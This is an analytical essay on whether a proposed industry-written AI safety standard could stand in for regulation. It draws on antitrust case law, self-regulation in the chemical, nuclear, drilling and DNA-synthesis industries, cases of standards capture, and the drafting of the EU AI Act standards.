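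Cost is the weaker part of the critics' case for frontier developers, because any company that can afford to train a competitive model can afford an audit. A standard that exempts less capable models would also spare most start-ups. The burden would reach them if insurers, hospitals and government buyers began to demand the certificate for every model.

Influence over the content of the standard is more worrying. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. There is a good safety reason for this, since dangers sometimes appear late. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the requirement would rule out every open model and remove some of the founders' lowest-priced competitors. An outsider reading the standard couldn't tell whether safety or commercial benefit had motivated the requirement.

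A company excluded by a safety requirement can use an antitrust suit to demand internal documents, question the people who wrote the requirement, and ask whether a less restrictive one would have worked as well. Under the Banks-Schiff bill, the company could still sue, but proof of a security purpose would end the case, whereas courts now decide such cases by the requirement's effects on competition. The 1984 research Act and its extensions are more cautious, because they reduce damages but still let courts weigh those effects.

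The Supreme Court has considered a case in which competitors regulated their own market. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheap competition, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The FTC sued, and the board argued that, as a state agency, it was immune from antitrust law.

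In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court rejected that defence. A board controlled by active market participants has immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and it is not enough that an official could step in. The supervisor must examine the substance of each anticompetitive decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market.

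The case concerned a board that a state legislature had created, and a private body has an even weaker claim. An older decision, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), is closer to SAFA's model. The exchange was a private body with legal duties to regulate its members. It made them cut their telephone and wire connections to two non-member brokers and refused to explain why. The Court allowed the brokers' antitrust claim, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review that kind of decision.

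Neither case limits what Congress may do, since Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can exempt anyone from it. But the dental case offers a sensible test for any exemption, and the Banks-Schiff bill would fail it. The Justice Department would be notified of an agreement but could not veto it. To stop the agreement, the department would have to persuade a judge, while the companies kept applying a restriction that their competitors and customers might not know about.

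## Have industry-written safety standards worked in other dangerous industries?

The best evidence on whether industry-written safety standards make anyone safer comes from industries that have tried them. American chemical companies, nuclear operators, offshore drillers and makers of synthetic DNA have all worked under standards they wrote themselves. Most of these standards had the support of far more companies than SAFA's would. But as with SAFA, the companies that had to follow the standards also controlled their content.

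### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

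The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the programme. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason for this leniency was antitrust law, which often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

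Only some chemical companies belonged to the association, and the same federal laws applied to members and non-members. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups to estimate the programme's effect beyond that of the law.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. If the law treats a spill of one pound of one chemical as an emergency but allows up to 5,000 pounds of another, a pound of the first counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry and a given year:

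relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than expected for its size and products. The researchers averaged the scores across each company's plants and tracked that average from year to year.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known companies. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Industry-wide pollution fell by almost half over the decade, so members were getting cleaner, but apparently not because of the programme.

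King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership made things worse. When they controlled for each company's permanent characteristics, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This method relies mainly on companies that join or leave, and most members had joined at the start. The result therefore does not support the programme, but it is only weak evidence of harm.

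In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger improved on the earlier comparison. They pointed out that companies choose whether to join, which could bias the results in either direction. Companies that find pollution hard to reduce might join to learn from others, making the programme look worse than it is, while those that were going to clean up anyway might join for the publicity, making it look better. They also distrusted some of the earlier study's data on output, because a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

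To separate the programme's effect from the choice to join, the researchers looked for factors that push a company to join but don't directly change pollution at the plant under study. For example, Dow Chemical might face pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joined, its plant in Louisiana would also be covered, but the pressure in New Jersey would give Dow no direct reason to pollute less there. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana still differs from pollution at similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a likely cause.

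*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of the average decline.

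If a company under pressure in New Jersey moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, this method could lead researchers to blame Responsible Care for pollution that the company had only relocated. Still, neither study found that the programme reduced pollution, and King and Lenox suggested that it might even increase pollution by making careless companies look careful. Once neighbours and campaigners stopped pressing such a company, it would have less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

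### Fewer accidents under the same programme

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69.3% reduction.

The raw figures don't show this. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research, counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12. The presentation argued that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join, and it corrected for this with a method like the one in the pollution study. It estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without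 the programme, compared with 1.32 with it.

That estimate is probably too high. It implies that, without Responsible Care, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members had. It is also based on only 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone could produce a result this large up to one time in ten. The effect on fatal accidents was not statistically significant. Another method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest the programme prevented accidents, but its effect could be anywhere from modest to large.

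A programme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution because companies have different reasons to do each. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance and liability costs. Closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents, and workers, who are most at risk, have a strong reason to help. Responsible Care kept senior managers focused on safety by making chief executives sign the annual report and discuss their record with their peers.

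Reducing routine pollution, however, often requires new equipment or a redesigned production process, so it takes money as well as the chief executive's attention. Much of the pollution was legal, so a company that reduced it might gain nothing. The programme worked best where companies already had something to lose. This suggests that a private AI standard would do more to prevent failures that drive away a developer's customers than to prevent harm to third parties.

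The association later changed the programme. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every participant had to be certified by an independent third party. The pollution and accident results above predate these changes, so they apply to a standard without outside checks, not to Responsible Care today. King now argues, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

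### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry had much stronger checks. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and told the government to write strict rules as well. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

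*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examines the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 American reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years.

An INPO inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. No utility could supply inspectors for its own plant. The team watched how people worked, including how operators handled emergencies in a simulator, and avoided checklists because it did not want staff to focus on satisfying them. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually can't do,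 so it could hire people who understood the plants as well as the staff did.

INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. If a site received a 4, its utility's chief executive had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

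A bad grade also cost money. The utilities insured their plants against damage and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they owned together, which charged less for sites with good grades. A separate system covers liability for harm to the public. The insurer required its customers to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight. No utility ever tried to leave INPO, but if one had, the insurer's board would probably have considered cancelling its cover.

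The public did not see the grades. INPO shared lessons from inspections with other operators without naming the site, and sent its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. But it met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and told the agency about serious problems it found at particular plants.

### What the institute itself contributed

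Nuclear plants became safer by several measures after the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported that plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and that one measure of radiation incidents had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO, treats this as a surprising success for self-regulation. Its title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could ruin every operator.

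It is very hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted for concentrated industries generally. Government oversight changed in the same years, and operators had their own reasons to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts. The chemical studies at least tried to separate a programme's effect from other influences, which nobody can do for INPO with national accident figures.

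A case where INPO disagreed with an operator is a better test of its contribution. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the response of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, so it arranged more inspections, called meetings and sent increasingly detailed letters. The problems continued until the NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting it. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

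INPO found the problems at Peach Bottom, understood them and refused to accept a poor plan, even though the plant's owner was one of its members. But it spent years trying to persuade the owner, and the plant shut down only when the NRC, a public authority with power over its licence, intervened. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox quote when they compare INPO with Responsible Care. Other operators learned from the case that INPO's criticism could end a career, which probably made its later criticism more effective without further orders.

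INPO also raised the standard above what the law required. A regulator has trouble punishing a plant that meets the minimum set by its licence but could do much better. Chief executives who hear their grades in front of their peers have a reason to aim higher. This is probably INPO's most distinctive contribution, and it adds to mandatory rules rather than replacing them.

The arrangement suited nuclear power unusually well because there were few operators and, as King and Lenox noted, government regulation had reduced economic competition between them. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers. AI developers would find that harder, because an engineer who inspects a competitor's model may learn how to outperform it. INPO still works closely with the NRC, the industry's regulator, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National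 Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

### Offshore drilling and the American Petroleum Institute

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. The industry had detailed safety standards, most of them from the American Petroleum Institute (API). Its federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service in the Interior Department, had copied many of those standards into its regulations, making them legally binding.

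The commission that investigated the disaster found that API had real technical expertise but was also the industry's main lobbyist. Stricter standards could make drilling more expensive, and API regularly opposed government rules that would have done so. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly failed to reflect best practice and had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department relied on those standards, so their weaknesses carried over into the law.

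Some of the gaps concerned the work that went wrong at Macondo. Drillers pump cement into a well to stop oil and gas from escaping up it. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and BP's contractor, Halliburton, used a cement mix that had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. Federal rules also didn't cover the test in which crews lower the pressure inside a well and watch for leaks.

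API had also led the opposition to a broader reform. From the early 2000s, the regulator tried to require every company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety, in addition to following specific equipment rules. Britain had adopted a similar approach after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and many companies operating in the Gulf already worked that way in the North Sea. API preferred voluntary practices. It also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped the regulator find risks earlier. The Interior Department did not announce the management system requirement until September 2010, after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain adopted its own.

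API's director for drilling policy, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). One blowout could reflect badly on BP alone, which had a long history of accidents on land, but the commission also had evidence about the industry. Operators in the Gulf had reported losing control of a well 79 times between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies drilled in both.

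The comparison with Europe suggests, but doesn't prove, that regulation mattered. Working conditions differ between the Gulf and the North Sea, and workplace deaths are a poor measure of blowout risk. The commission criticised BP for watching its injury rate closely while neglecting the rarer failures that destroy whole plants. The evidence about the standards is more direct because it comes from people in the industry and from the absence of rules on cement and pressure tests.

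After the BP oil spill, the government issued stricter environmental and safety regulations, and oil companies developed new equipment for containing spills. *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) describes a later report that raised doubts about how long the industry's effort would last, because the industry had been cutting its research for 20 years and had spent most of its remaining research money on finding and producing oil.

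According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission wanted an independent public agency to oversee safety and an industry institute, modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO, to supplement the agency's work. It did not conclude that the industry should stop writing standards. Scientific American's *Safety First* noted that oil companies might need an antitrust exemption to inspect each other as nuclear operators do, and that drilling rigs vary more than reactors.

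The drilling case shows a risk in having legislators turn a SAFA standard into law. Copying a private standard into law makes it apply to everyone and adds penalties for breaking it, but doesn't make it stricter. A regulator without the expertise to write its own standard may also be unable to tell that the one it copied is too weak.

### The gene synthesis consortium

Biologists can order custom DNA from manufacturers. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could order part of a dangerous pathogen, so responsible companies check the sequence and the customer. In November 2009, five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. They claimed about 80% of the world's production capacity between them, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

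This is the closest of the four cases to SAFA. A handful of leading companies wrote the standard before any disaster, and for many years no government required it. The industry consortium required a company to show that it could screen orders when it joined, but did not require another test afterwards, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The standard did have an outside reference point, because its requirements closely resembled voluntary guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services.

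By 2022 the consortium had grown from five members to 23. Its estimated share of the market was still about 80%, according to an undated text by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. NTI concluded that about one order in five probably went unscreened. This estimate is rough because a company can screen without joining, and market share isn't the same as share of orders. But the 18 new members do not seem to have brought the consortium much closer to full coverage.

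Coverage of 80% would be very good for most safety standards, but it is much less reassuring against deliberate misuse, because the customers who cause the most concern can buy from companies outside the consortium. Attacks are also far too rare to count and compare, as economists did with chemical accidents. Coverage is therefore the main thing anyone can measure, and it is weak evidence of how much safer the consortium has made the world.

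Many DNA manufacturers now want the law to require screening. Screening costs money, and companies that skip it can charge less. For *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) interviewed DNA manufacturers and scientists for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and found support for a mandate. In The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an executive at one manufacturer also called for national standards, oversight and "real consequences" for companies that ignore the standards.

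A mandate could also protect large companies from smaller competitors, as critics fear with SAFA. The AEI report argues that free screening software has made compliance cheap. It also cites a British analysis that estimated security benefits of about £3.50 for every £1 spent, although any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Small manufacturers would have more reason to worry if the law required a particular commercial tool.

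By 2026 governments had begun to act on synthetic DNA screening. On 29 January, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make manufacturers screen their orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The executive branch designed a screening policy for federally funded science, but NTI pointed out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that only Congress could extend it to all other buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, described parallel work in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and named gridlock in Congress as one of the main obstacles in the United States.

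A national law would not solve the whole problem. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, warned that an American screening mandate alone could drive customers and manufacturers to countries without one (NSCEB, 2024). The consortium's standards can reach companies in other countries more easily than a national law can. Hopkins thinks a mandate in a large market could overcome this problem, because foreign companies that want to sell to American customers would have to screen too.

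The companies' support for a law is evidence about their standard because they know the screening system better than anyone. After more than 15 years, many of them don't think a voluntary version is enough. Life scientists and builders of AI systems have expressed a similar view by signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter asking legislators to make screening compulsory.

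### The four cases against the six requirements

The table compares each standard with the six requirements for replacing a mandatory rule. It describes Responsible Care before outside certification, drilling before the 2010 disaster, INPO as the Deepwater Horizon commission described it, and DNA screening before the government policies of 2026.

| Requirement | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Nuclear power: INPO | Drilling: API standards | DNA: screening consortium |
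|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate level | Companies set their own targets | Above the legal minimum | Low, with gaps on cement and pressure tests | Close to voluntary government guidance |
| Full coverage | About a third of plants | Every operator | Every operator where copied into law; otherwise voluntary | About 80% of the market |
| Independent checking | None | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities, plus the NRC and insurers | By the regulator where copied into law | On joining only |
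| Costly breach | No expulsions | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, shutdown by the NRC | Legal penalties where copied into law | No legal penalty |
| No loosening by the companies alone | Not met | Not met for INPO's standards, but the NRC's rules stayed in force | Legally met, but the regulator relied on API's text | Not met |
| Information for the public | From emissions reports required by law, not from the programme | Grades secret, serious problems reported to the NRC | API opposed better incident reporting | No results after joining, since there was no retest |

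INPO comes closest to meeting the requirements, but it needed the NRC to meet several of them. It also did badly on public information, since people living near a reactor could not find out whether it had received a grade of 1 or 4. INPO argued for keeping grades secret because operators speak more freely when their failures stay private, which may well be true. But an industry without outside supervision could not expect the public to accept secret grades.

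None of the four standards met all six requirements without help from a public authority. These cases are a small, non-random sample, so they don't prove that no private standard could.

### How the choice of cases affects the conclusion

The timing of private safety standards makes them look more effective than they are. Nash studied environmental codes written by American trade associations and found that they arose only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. The chemical industry wrote Responsible Care after Bhopal, and the nuclear industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island. An industry that writes a standard after its worst accident will probably look safer in the following years even if the standard does nothing, because such disasters are rare and because frightened managers and officials are making other changes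 at the same time.

Relying on well-documented cases can also make private standards look worse than they are. The Deepwater Horizon commission examined API's standards because a rig had exploded. Had the well held, few people outside the industry would have read those standards, though they would have been just as weak. National commissions don't investigate modest standards that quietly prevent accidents, and INPO has a book about it because its success surprised people. We therefore can't tell from four cases like these how often private standards work.

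The cases from other industries are most useful for learning how safety standards work and fail. The studies of Responsible Care compare plants inside and outside the programme in the same years, so their findings don't depend on picking a famous success or failure. Peach Bottom shows what a private inspector could do and where it needed a regulator, whatever happened at other plants. Macondo alone is enough to refute the claim that technical expertise guarantees an adequate standard.

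Chemical companies, nuclear operators and drillers all had a public regulator, which is a bigger problem for the question about SAFA. Their records mostly show what a private standard adds to mandatory rules, not what happens when it replaces them. Only the gene synthesis consortium operated for years without a legal requirement behind it, and no one has measured its results.

The Deepwater Horizon commission described two cases in which voluntary standards came closer to replacing mandatory rules. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme meant to fill a gap in the law. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to see how badly a fall in house prices could hurt them. In the second case, electric utilities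 that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan for handling it, and the EPA stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam holding ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons across the surrounding county.

Both replacements failed, but the commission had chosen them as warnings in a report explaining a disaster. It would have had no reason to include a voluntary plan that had kept the ash in place.

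## How have companies shaped standards in their own favour?

Offshore drillers wrote standards that almost every operator could already meet. Companies can also write a requirement that a competitor's product doesn't meet, or a test that measures something other than the danger. Critics often treat these problems as one, although they need different remedies.

A weak standard requires too little, so the remedy is to require more. An exclusionary standard keeps a competitor out without a good safety reason. It may already be very strict, and making it stricter would then make it worse. A misdirected standard measures the wrong thing, so raising the pass mark doesn't help. For example, a test might count how often an AI model refuses direct requests for help making a pathogen. A model could refuse every time and still help someone who splits the request into twenty innocent-looking questions.

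### Steel conduit and the National Electrical Code

Electricians run wires through walls and floors inside tubing called conduit. The National Electrical Code, the main American standard for wiring, permitted steel conduit. In 1978 the manufacturer Carlon proposed adding its flexible plastic tubing to the code.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Its members include manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and government officials. At the oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), a lawsuit over the Code, a lawyer told the US Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the Code word for word and 19 more with amendments. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories also relied on it, so a product missing from the Code was hard to sell even where the Code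 was not law.

Proposals went first to a specialist panel and then to a member vote at the association's annual meeting. The panel approved the plastic tubing in December 1979, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Any of the association's approximately 31,500 members could vote at the May 1980 meeting if they had belonged for at least 30 days.

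Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the plastic. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Carlon lost by 394 to 390, but would have won by 390 to 164 without the steel companies' 230 votes.

Carlon appealed within the association and lost, so its parent company, Indian Head, sued. The jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process, even though Allied hadn't broken the rules, and set damages at $3.8 million before tripling. The trial judge overturned the verdict because he thought that influencing the association was like lobbying a legislature, which antitrust law allows. An appeals court disagreed.

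The US Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a private association doesn't become a kind of legislature just because legislatures copy its code. People are expected to take sides in politics, but a private standard helps competition only if something stops members with money at stake from biasing it. Following an association's rules doesn't excuse a member's conduct if the rules lack such safeguards, so Allied's compliance was no defence.

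The ruling covered only the harm from the Code's own influence in the market. Carlon did not seek damages for sales it lost where governments had adopted the Code, because companies are immune from antitrust liability for restraints that a government validly imposes. If legislators copied into law an AI standard that excluded a developer, that developer would also have difficulty recovering damages for sales lost because of the law.

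The case clearly shows an attempt to exclude a competitor. It is harder to say whether the resulting standard was wrong. There was scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire, and one of the justices said at oral argument that the jury had found the steel companies sincere in thinking it unsafe. The association added the tubing to the Code in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three storeys. The steel makers may have been partly right about the fire risk while acting mainly to protect their sales.

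### A letter about a boiler part

Companies can exclude a competitor without changing a standard if they control how people interpret it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers that most states have made law. A boiler can explode if it heats too little water, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge.

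McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 it lost a major customer to a newcomer, Hydrolevel. Some Hydrolevel models waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that surges and bubbles in the water wouldn't keep switching the boiler off.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp* describes how he and a colleague took the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, to dinner in Chicago. James then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. Hardin suggested changes, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

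ASME's staff didn't know about Hardin's part in the letter and passed it to him to answer. The rules let him reply without consulting the subcommittee if he called the reply unofficial. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) recounts that he wrote that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply on the society's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

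Hydrolevel found out in early 1972 through a former customer who had a copy, and it demanded a correction. By then James had replaced Hardin as chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of the discussion but helped draft part of the reply. ASME now accepted a time delay as long as the device still cut off the fuel before the water fell too far. Many customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

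Hardin's letter was meant to exclude a competitor by judging its device on the wrong criterion. The code limited how low the water could fall, but Hardin focused on whether the device had a delay. A delay matters only if it is long enough for the water to fall below that limit.

James's role came out at a Senate hearing, and Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer, a boiler insurer, settled for about $800,000 in total. ASME kept contesting the case, arguing that it had gained nothing and shouldn't be liable for volunteers acting on their own. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. The Court reasoned that ASME's officials had influence because of its reputation, and that ASME was in the best position to prevent them from abusing it. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had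 approved, it would have a reason not to look for abuse. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million, according to the university.

An AI standard would leave at least as much room for interpretation. A requirement to test a model "adequately" means little until someone decides which tests are adequate, and that person could favour one developer's methods over another's.

### What the open procedures achieved

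Both associations had procedures that gave outsiders some way to object, which a closed consortium would not have. Carlon could propose a change, win over a panel drawn from many interests, contest the vote, and try again later. Hydrolevel could request an official copy of Hardin's letter and get the full subcommittee to reconsider it, though the process was too slow to save the company.

Allied could also recruit voters because membership was open to anyone. In a closed consortium, the interested companies already hold the votes, so they don't need to recruit anyone. The Supreme Court's remedy in *Allied Tube* went beyond open membership to safeguards against members with a financial interest. SAFA, as reported so far, would have neither open membership nor those safeguards.

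Court records may overrepresent standards that exclude competitors, compared with standards that are too weak. An excluded competitor can sue, but antitrust law usually gives no claim to people whom a weak standard fails to protect. Evidence of weak standards is more likely to come from accident investigations or from people who watch the drafting.

### Who writes Europe's technical standards for AI

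The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for AI systems in sensitive areas such as education, employment and the courts, and leaves the details to technical standards. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The work has run late, so most of the evidence concerns the people writing the standards and the drafts they considered.

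CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, compiled its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom other users' posts described as participants and a few from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one.

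The count comes from a group that campaigns against corporate influence, relies on what people write about themselves, and is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. The campaign group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants looking for clients probably have more reason to advertise their membership than civil servants do.

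In January 2025 the European Commission nevertheless agreed that industry was in the majority on the committee. By February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it was citing an internal questionnaire from 2025. In those results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The membership may have changed, or some of the "independents" may be people whom the campaigners counted as consultants. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because the results are on a members-only platform.

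Even if most participants were company employees, that wouldn't prove that the standards are biased. Many people who understand AI systems work for companies that make them, and the Commission called industry's large share "a functional feature" of technical work. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert said that people from seven countries had made the same argument and turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, so their accounts are hard to check. However, a group representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

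Better evidence comes from what companies tried to put into the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard under the AI Act, according to an expert who sits on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European text.

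The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects thousands of loan applicants who will never find out why. They suffer serious harm, but the bank's own risk is small because few of them will sue. The bank could manage that risk very well without fixing the software.

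The proposal would have produced a misdirected standard. It might also have been weak, since the same expert complained that international AI standards contain too few of the firm requirements that cost industry money. ISO/IEC 42001 was designed before the Act existed and for a different purpose, so its poor fit isn't evidence of a plot. Companies can benefit from a misdirected standard by proposing the one they already follow. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for a civil liberties group, said that committees often start with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company with a policy already written can set the terms.

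The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission had leverage because no standard takes legal effect under the Act without its approval. Seven of its officials also follow the committee as observers, and it reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. SAFA's members would face no comparable reviewer if they chose a definition of risk that suited them.

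Corporate Europe Observatory still objects to the secrecy of the process. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman's inquiry was still open in May 2026, when she wrote to the Commission about a meeting (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, some academics urged the Commission to use the delay to issue its own specifications after a more open public process. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

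### How the EU Code of Practice was drafted

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In September 2024 the Commission gave the job of writing it to 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rather than to a standards committee. About 1,000 participants could comment on drafts through plenary sessions and workshops.

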